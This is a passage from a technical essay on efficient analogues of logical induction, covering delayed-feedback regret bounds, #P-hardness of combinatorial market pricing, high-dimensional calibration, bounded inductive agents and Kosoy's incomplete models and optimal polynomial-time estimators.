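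Newer algorithms avoid running separate copies, but their regret bounds still grow with the delay. Qiu, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Online Convex Optimization With Delayed Feedback*, obtain regret of order √(T + D) for convex losses, where D is the sum of all the delays. For losses with enough curvature, the regret can instead be of order log T times the largest number of answers outstanding at once. Both bounds are useful when most answers arrive fairly soon.

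Suppose the answer to question n arrives on round 2n, as in the earlier example with LIA and slow proofs. If we count delays only up to the last round, D is about T²/4, so √(T + D) is about T/2. At any time, about half of the questions asked so far are unanswered, so the other bound also grows at least in proportion to T. Neither bound shows that the average regret per round ever becomes small.

A better algorithm wouldn't help. Suppose we divide 16,383 rounds into blocks of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 8,192 rounds, and one coin flip per block decides the answer to every question in it. No answer arrives until its block is over, so any forecaster's expected loss is half a point per round. If one expert always says yes and another always says no, the better of the two beats the forecaster by 4,096 points on average. That is a quarter of the number of rounds, and the fraction stays the same however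 many blocks we add.

This doesn't contradict the existence of logical inductors. Regret includes all of the forecaster's mistakes in such a sequence, but the logical induction criterion leaves out most of them, because a trader with a limited budget can place only a few bets before it has to wait for the answers.

### When questions are linked

Logical induction involves pricing many sentences at once when their truth values constrain one another. Economists have studied a similar problem in combinatorial prediction markets, which take bets on combinations of events, such as "the Democrat wins in Ohio and Florida but not in Texas".

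Robin Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule sets prices in such a market without searching for a fixed point. If the market has sold q_i shares in outcome i, the price of that outcome is

e^(q_i/b) / Σ e^(q_j/b),

where the sum runs over all outcomes j, and a larger b makes prices move more slowly. The price rises during a purchase, so the buyer pays a gradually increasing amount for each share. The price of a combination is the sum of the prices of the outcomes in which it is true. All logical relations therefore hold exactly at all times. If there are n outcomes, the market maker can lose at most b ln n dollars.

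Chen and colleagues point out that these prices have the same form as the weights in prediction with expert advice, with one expert for each outcome. Fifty yes-or-no events have 2^50, or about 10^15, possible combined outcomes. Going from 1,000 outcomes to 2^50 raises the limit on the market maker's loss only fivefold and the regret limit for 10,000 rounds only from 186 to 416, but the sum in the price formula then has about 10^15 terms.

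There is probably no fast algorithm for computing the prices. Chen and colleagues proved that the problem is #P-hard even if people can bet only on statements of the form "A or B", where A and B are events or their negations. #P is the class of problems that involve counting the solutions to an NP problem, which is believed to be much harder than deciding whether one exists.

The proof uses purchases to count solutions. Two events A and B have four possible outcomes, each starting with a term of 1 in the sum. If someone buys b ln 4 shares of "A or B", the terms for the three outcomes where it is true rise to 4 and the other stays at 1, so the sum becomes 13. Dividing by 4 and rounding down gives 3, the number of outcomes that satisfy "A or B".

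With N events and k such conditions, a trader buys b ln 2^N shares of each condition. The term for each outcome that satisfies all of them becomes (2^N)^k, and the other terms add up to less than that, as long as at least one outcome satisfies every condition, which is easy to check here. The total can be computed from the prices before and after each purchase, and dividing it by (2^N)^k and rounding down gives the number of solutions. A fast way to compute prices would therefore give a fast way to count the solutions, a problem known to be #P-hard.

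*Efficiency of Constant Log Utility Market Makers* (2025) extends the hardness result to other market makers whose prices come from certain utility functions. Restricting the bets further can make pricing easier. Chen and colleagues cite a polynomial-time method for knockout tournaments in which people bet on how far each team will advance. For bets on the position in which a horse finishes a race, exact pricing is #P-hard, but they give an approximate method that still limits the market maker's loss. With 10 horses, this method stores 100 numbers, one for each horse and position, instead of one for each of the 3.6 million possible rankings.

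The hardness results concern prices that respect every logical relation exactly on every round. The logical induction criterion doesn't require this. An efficient analogue could enforce only the relations whose violations some simple trader can profit from.

### Calibration in many dimensions

Adding gamblers to a pool takes little extra computation when each round has one yes-or-no question, because their combined orders still depend on only one price. Forecasting many events at once is harder. With 20 events and probabilities in steps of 10 percentage points, there are 11^20, or about 7 × 10^20, possible lists of forecasts. Calibration requires that on the days with a particular list, each event happens about as often as that list indicates. A forecaster may never use the same list twice, in which case the outcomes can't be expected to match its forecasts.

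*(weak) Calibration is Computationally Hard* (Hazan and Kakade, 2012) considers forecasts for a single event with many possible outcomes. In weak calibration, the tests are continuous functions of the forecast, much like the orders of LIA's traders. A deterministic forecaster can pass them all in the long run. Hazan and Kakade proved that if such a forecaster could do this efficiently at high accuracy, randomised programs could solve every PPAD problem, including the search for Brouwer fixed points, in polynomial time. Most researchers doubt that they can.

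Hazan and Kakade use the forecaster to find an approximate equilibrium of a two-player game. On each round, it predicts what both players will do. Each player then chooses a nearly optimal response to the other's predicted behaviour, and these responses become the outcome. If the forecasts are calibrated, the predicted behaviour must on average match the responses to it. They show that picking a round at random then gives, with probability above one half, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain much by switching.

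The result covers only deterministic forecasters, and only if the error must shrink as the number of outcomes d grows. In *High dimensional online calibration in polynomial time* (2025), Peng found a randomised method that needs a number of days polynomial in d to reach any fixed accuracy. It computes the outcome frequencies over recent windows of many different lengths and uses the frequencies from one randomly chosen window as its forecast.

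The method works because the frequencies can't keep changing at every scale. If the average over a long window is a poor forecast for the shorter windows within it, then entropy, which measures how spread out the outcomes are, must be lower on average in the shorter windows. Entropy can't exceed ln d or fall below zero, so with enough window lengths most of the forecasts have to be good.

Fishelson and Mohri (2026), in *High-Dimensional Online Calibration from Harmonic Weights*, obtained the first such result for d yes-or-no events at once. Their method also needs no search for a fixed point. Each day, it stores an average of the past outcomes in which the latest has weight 1, the one before it 1/3, then 1/5, and so on. It then picks one of the stored averages at random, using the same weights. To reach a fixed average error ε, it needs d^(O(1/ε)) rounds, which grows polynomially with d,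 whereas the best earlier bound, (1/ε)^(O(d)), grew exponentially.

These waiting times can be very long even though they grow polynomially. With the settings in Peng's outline, ten possible outcomes and an average error of 0.1 require 230 window lengths and about 10^920 days. Fishelson and Mohri's bound doesn't depend on the number of dimensions if the forecasts are points in a ball and the error is the ordinary distance, but the constants in their proof still give about 10^123 rounds for the same error. The methods may do much better than that, since people seldom optimize the constants in proofs of this kind. But Peng proved that no forecaster, however much it computes each day, can guarantee an error that shrinks like 1/d in a number of days that is polynomial in d.

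Peng's forecaster is an extreme example of the tradeoff that Garrabrant and colleagues expected for logical inductors. It needs only about d log(1/ε) steps a day because it replaces the search for a fixed point with random choices among simple averages. But its guarantee takes far longer to apply than anyone could wait, even though the forecaster gets every answer before the next forecast is due.

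## Bounded inductive agents and other weakened criteria

No polynomial-time market can withstand every polynomial-time trader, so an efficient analogue of logical induction needs a different criterion. It should also include some account of how much computation it requires. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a review of research directions in AI safety, notes that logical inductor theory gives no effective estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for various tasks. Two of the three alternatives below come with running times.

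### Agents that test promises

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, replace the market with an agent that makes one decision after another. In each round, the agent picks one option from a finite list, announces an estimate of its reward, and receives a reward between 0 and 1 before the next round begins. A hypothesis is a program that recommends an option in each round and promises a reward for it. For a given set of hypotheses, the agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent (BRIA) if it meets two conditions:

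- It doesn't overestimate. The average of its estimates minus its rewards is at most zero in the limit.
- It covers every hypothesis. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must have tested it by choosing the options it recommends. Over those tests, the total of rewards minus promises must fall without limit.

Either condition alone is easy to meet. An agent that always estimates 0 never overestimates, and an agent that always estimates 1 covers every hypothesis because no hypothesis's estimate can exceed 1.

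Together they are much more demanding. Suppose that in round t the agent can take either a known amount x or the 2^t-th binary digit of pi, which is 0 or 1. A hypothesis that recommends x and promises x always keeps its promise, so the agent's estimate can be below x only finitely often. Another hypothesis recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If nobody can predict these digits efficiently, they average 0.5 on any tests the agent chooses, so the estimate must eventually be at least 0.49 as well. The same holds for any other promise below 0.5, such as 0.499. Since the agent may not overestimate, it has to earn the larger of x and 0.5 on average, which it can do only by taking the digit when x is below 0.5 and x when it is above.

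The agent needs the promises because comparing policies by their average rewards can mislead it. Suppose the agent picks one of several numbers each round and receives that number as its reward. One policy picks the largest number, and another picks the smallest number above 0.5 if there is one. If the agent tests the first policy mostly in rounds where every number is small, that policy will have the lower average although it is never worse in any given round. A hypothesis that promises exactly the largest number available avoids this problem, because the agent compares the reward with the promise for the same round.

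### An auction in every round

Oesterheld and colleagues construct a BRIA by holding an auction in every round. Each hypothesis starts with no money. It bids the reward it promises or all the money it has, whichever is less. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and announces the winning bid as its estimate. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward. Every hypothesis also gets an allowance, for example 1/(n × i²) for hypothesis i in round n. The total allowance per round shrinks to zero, but each hypothesis receives an unlimited amount over all rounds.

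For example, suppose the options are a sure reward of 0.6 and a reward equal to a distant binary digit of pi. Hypothesis 1 recommends the sure reward and promises 0.6. Hypothesis 2 recommends the digit and promises 0.9. Both bid zero in round 1. If Hypothesis 1 wins the tie, it ends the round with 1.6, which is the reward plus an allowance of 1. It can then bid 0.6 in every later round, and it breaks even whenever it wins.

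Hypothesis 2 has to save its allowances, which reach 0.6125 by round 7. It then outbids Hypothesis 1, and the agent takes the digit. If the digit is 0, Hypothesis 2 loses its savings and can't win again until round 73. If it loses then too, its next chance is in round 800. If the digit is 1, Hypothesis 2 can bid again immediately, but it is paying more than 0.6 for a digit worth 0.5 on average. Its allowances over the first million rounds add up to about 3.6, and each test costs it at least 0.1 on average, so the agent takes the digit at most about 36 times on average in those rounds.

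### Does the guarantee have a rate?

The BRIA criterion does not specify how quickly an agent must learn, and the paper's theorems about it concern behavior in the limit. Oesterheld and colleagues argue that no theory could specify the best way for an agent to use, say, ten hours of computing on an arbitrary problem, so they require only that agents learn eventually.

The auction does better than the criterion requires. No hypothesis can bid more than it has, so none can go into debt. Their combined money equals the allowances paid out minus the agent's total overestimation, so the overestimation can never exceed the allowances. With the allowances in the example, this limit is about 24 for a million rounds, regardless of the number of hypotheses.

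Small allowances delay the testing of good hypotheses, however. Suppose the tenth hypothesis on the list recommends an option that always yields a reward of 0.9, while the others never bid more than 0.6. Its allowances must add up to 0.6 before the agent first tries its option, which takes about 6 × 10^25 rounds. Allowances of 1/(√n × i²) also meet the requirements of the proof and shorten the delay to less than a thousand rounds. The table compares the two allowance schedules, assuming all hypotheses take part from the start.

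| Allowance for hypothesis i in round n | Second hypothesis can outbid 0.6 | Third | Tenth | Limit on average overestimation over a million rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/(n × i²) | round 7 | round 125 | about round 6 × 10^25 | 0.00002 |
| 1/(√n × i²) | round 5 | round 13 | round 945 | 0.003 |

The larger allowances also let us bound the reward the agent misses. A hypothesis that always keeps its promises never loses money by winning, so once its allowances add up to 1, it can bid its full promise in every round. The tenth hypothesis reaches this point after about 2,600 rounds. From then on, the agent's estimate is at least as high as that hypothesis's promise. Over a million rounds, the agent's total reward is therefore at most 5,900 below the total the hypothesis promised (2,600 for the early rounds and 3,300 for overestimation), or about 0.006 per round.

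### The running time

Suppose every hypothesis takes at most on the order of g(t) steps in round t, for example t². Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the auction then takes on the order of g(t) × q(t) steps, where q can be any quickly computable function that grows without limit, however slowly.

The auction avoids both of the hard searches in LIA. The bids don't depend on the result of the auction, so there is no fixed point to find, and the agent only has to pick the highest bid. Every bet pays out in the same round, so there are no consistent worlds to check, and each hypothesis's wealth is a single number.

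The slow growth of q is only a modest advantage, because q also limits how many hypotheses the agent can run. If q(t) is log₂ log₂ t, the agent runs at most about four hypotheses by round one million and about eight by round 10^80. A user with a thousand useful hypotheses would run them all from the start, using a thousand times the computation of one, which is practical if each is fast.

The agent needs some extra factor of running time to cover every hypothesis that runs in order g(t) steps. If the agent were that fast too, a hypothesis could run the agent's program, recommend an option the agent doesn't choose, and promise a reward of 1. Provided that in infinitely many rounds the agent has a choice and estimates a reward below 1, it would reject this hypothesis infinitely often without ever testing it. The same kind of argument rules out polynomial-time logical inductors, but here the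 only consequence is the extra factor q in the agent's running time.

### What bounded inductive agents give up

The largest concession is that every reward must arrive before the next round. In round 100, the example uses the 2^100th digit of pi (2^100 is about 10^30), and something other than the agent has to compute that digit in time for the reward to arrive. The theory therefore describes how a slow reasoner should behave when a faster one checks its answers, and it doesn't cover conjectures that may go unproved for centuries.

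The agent also estimates only the reward of the option it chooses, and its estimates don't have to be consistent with one another. For example, its estimates for bets on φ and on "not φ" needn't add up to 1. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a modified criterion could imply the coherence that logical inductors have.

The BRIA criterion is designed not to require low regret, the standard used for prediction with expert advice. Suppose option A always pays 0.5, and option B pays 1 if the agent's program chooses A and 0 if it chooses B. An agent that chooses A gets 0.5 but could have had 1, and one that chooses B gets 0 but could have had 0.5, so a deterministic agent has a regret of 0.5 in every round, whichever option it chooses. A BRIA learns to choose A.

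Agents that choose at random, in a way the environment can't predict, can achieve low regret. But Oesterheld and colleagues give an example where achieving low regret lowers the reward. If p is the probability that the agent chooses A, then A gives a reward of 1/4 + p/2, and B gives p/4 more than A. Always choosing B gives zero regret but a reward of only 1/4, while always choosing A gives a regret of 1/4 and a reward of 3/4. The case against regret as a criterion is convincing for problems like this, where the environment predicts the agent. In ordinary problems, low regret is still achievable and is the stronger guarantee.

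Because a BRIA must test hypotheses, it avoids the problem of the agent that consults a logical inductor and keeps choosing 5 units of utility over 10. With rewards rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, a hypothesis that recommends the 10 and promises its exact value is always accurate, so the BRIA can reject it only finitely often.

However, we can predict little about how two BRIAs will play against each other from the criterion alone. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that they can settle close to any pattern of play that gives each player more than it could guarantee itself with a single fixed move. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this includes steady cooperation, even though each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. The researchers consider this an advantage.

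The paper describes its theory as partly inspired by logical induction, so the theory is better evidence for Kosoy's view than context tree weighting or boosting, which people developed without the corresponding ideal. But the auction is fast because it leaves out unsettled questions and the logical relations between them. The paper contains proofs but no experiments, and it ends with the question of whether the theory can help build better real-world systems.

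### Forecasts from partial descriptions

Kosoy (2017), in *Forecasting using incomplete models*, keeps logical induction's market but drops formal logic. Suppose bits arrive in pairs, and the second bit of each pair copies the first, but the first bits follow no discoverable pattern. A Bayesian mixture needs a hypothesis that assigns probabilities to all the bits, and it may not contain a good one. An incomplete model can specify the copying rule without assigning probabilities to the first bits.

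Formally, an incomplete model is a convex set of probability distributions over infinite sequences of observations, where convex means that any weighted average of members is also a member. For the copying rule, the set contains every distribution in which all the pairs match with certainty. The main theorem is that, for any countable list of incomplete models, some forecaster's predictions converge, with probability 1, to every model on the list that the true process satisfies, even if there are several. This convergence is weaker than the merging of opinions between Bayesians because it covers only a limited stretch of the future, whose length the user chooses.

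The proof assigns gamblers to each model. For example, a sensor that reports 0, 1 or 2 and has a 30% chance of giving a uniformly random reading will give each reading with probability at least 10%, whatever it is measuring. If the forecaster assigns only 5% probability to a 0, a gambler can buy a share in that outcome for 5 cents that is worth at least 10 cents on average. More generally, whenever a forecast lies outside a convex set of distributions, some bet is favourable under every distribution in the set. As in LIA, the prices limit what each gambler can win, so the forecasts can't keep violating a true model.

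The theorem gives no convergence rate, but Kosoy's bound on a gambler's winnings, from the 2017 thread, gives one in simple cases. Suppose the weights are LIA's and the first gambler on the list bets on the copying rule. After seeing the first bit of each pair, the gambler buys one share in a match if the price is 90 cents or less, and it reduces its order smoothly to zero just above that price. It never risks a full dollar, so the bound limits its winnings to $8. It earns at least 10 cents on each full share, so the forecaster can price a match at 90 cents or less for at most 80 pairs.

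Kosoy's result doesn't provide an efficient algorithm for any class of models. The prices cover entire infinite sequences, and Kosoy uses an infinite-dimensional fixed-point theorem to prove that they exist. She writes that the paper avoids analysing computational complexity, but notes that a forecaster always needs more computing time than any of the models it uses.

Efficient methods exist for some special cases. If only the next observation matters, the copying rule is an example of "sleeping experts", an older framework in which each expert makes predictions only at certain times. If the next observation is also a yes-or-no event, defensive forecasting finds the price quickly. Kosoy's theorem also handles partial descriptions of a long future, but she gives no algorithm for that part.

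### Estimates that no fast rival can improve

In *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, Kosoy (2016) proposed a criterion without a market a few weeks before MIRI announced logical induction. Her example, a bet on whether the number 7,614,829 on a passing car is prime, shows that the right probability depends on how much computation is available. About one in 16 numbers of this size is prime. This one is odd and not divisible by 3 or 5, which raises the probability to about 24%. (Kosoy rounds and gets 22%.) Someone with time to rule out 7, 11 and 13 as well would say about 33%. With even more time, they would find that 271 divides the number, and the probability would drop to zero.

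The definition needs a set of questions and, for each size k, a probability distribution over the questions of that size. An estimator is a program that answers in time polynomial in k. It is optimal if, for every polynomial-time rival,

its mean squared error ≤ the rival's mean squared error + ε(k),

where ε(k) becomes negligible as k grows. An optimal estimator may still have a large error. Cryptographers can construct yes-or-no questions that no efficient program answers noticeably better than by guessing, if certain standard assumptions hold. For these, the constant estimate 1/2 is optimal, although its squared error is always 1/4.

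Kosoy proves that, under suitable conditions, optimal estimates behave like probabilities. They are well calibrated, they add up correctly for mutually exclusive events, and any two optimal estimators for the same problem nearly agree on average. This restores some of the coherence that BRIAs lack, but only on average over the chosen distribution.

Some problems have no optimal estimator. Suppose the question of size k is whether the kth computer program ever halts. One rival always answers yes and another always answers no, so for every k one of them has no error. An optimal estimator would have to be almost as good as both and would therefore answer nearly every question correctly, which is impossible because no program can decide halting. This argument doesn't apply to a logical inductor, because a trader that bets against halting collects nothing unless someone proves that the program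 runs forever.

One way around the problem is to give the estimator an advice string, a short piece of extra information that depends on the size of the question but not on the question itself. Kosoy proves that with advice of logarithmic length, every problem has an optimal estimator in a somewhat looser sense. The advice is the best program of that length, and the estimator runs it. But finding the advice may take enormous computation or be impossible, so the theorem doesn't provide a way to build an estimator.

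Her other existence theorem is more useful because its estimator needs no advice if a program can efficiently generate questions together with their answers, or at least unbiased estimates of the answers. This is often possible even when the questions are hard to answer. For example, one can multiply two large primes and then ask for a digit of the smaller one, given the product. The estimator generates a sample of such questions, runs every program of up to about log₂ k bits for k steps, and uses the one with the smallest squared error on the sample. This is empirical risk minimisation over programs, and it takes polynomial time because there are only about 2k programs.

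For k = 1,000,000, the construction tries about a million programs of up to 19 bits on 130,321 sample questions. That takes up to 1.4 × 10^17 steps, which would take more than four years at a billion steps per second. If the sampled answers are exact, the chosen program's mean squared error is within 0.02 of the lowest among these programs, with 99% confidence. Including 100-bit programs would require a k of about 10^30.

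The looser sense of "optimal" in both existence theorems also permits very long delays. Let ε(k) now be the estimator's excess error over a given rival when each program may run for k steps. Optimality in this sense requires only that the sum of ε(k)/(k log₂ k) over all k stay below a finite limit, which can differ between rivals. If the excess error were 1, the worst possible for a yes-or-no question, at every k from 10 to 10^1024, this would add less than 5 to the sum.

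Problems with an efficient sampler are arguably a "large natural class", so this theorem comes close to what Kosoy predicted a year later for logical induction. It does not cover statements such as "there are no odd perfect numbers", for which nobody knows how long a bet would take to settle. The algorithm is efficient only in that it runs in polynomial time. Replacing its exhaustive search with programs proposed by a language model, as Singhal and colleagues did for ordinary learning tasks, could make it usable, but it would no longer be guaranteed to match every short program.
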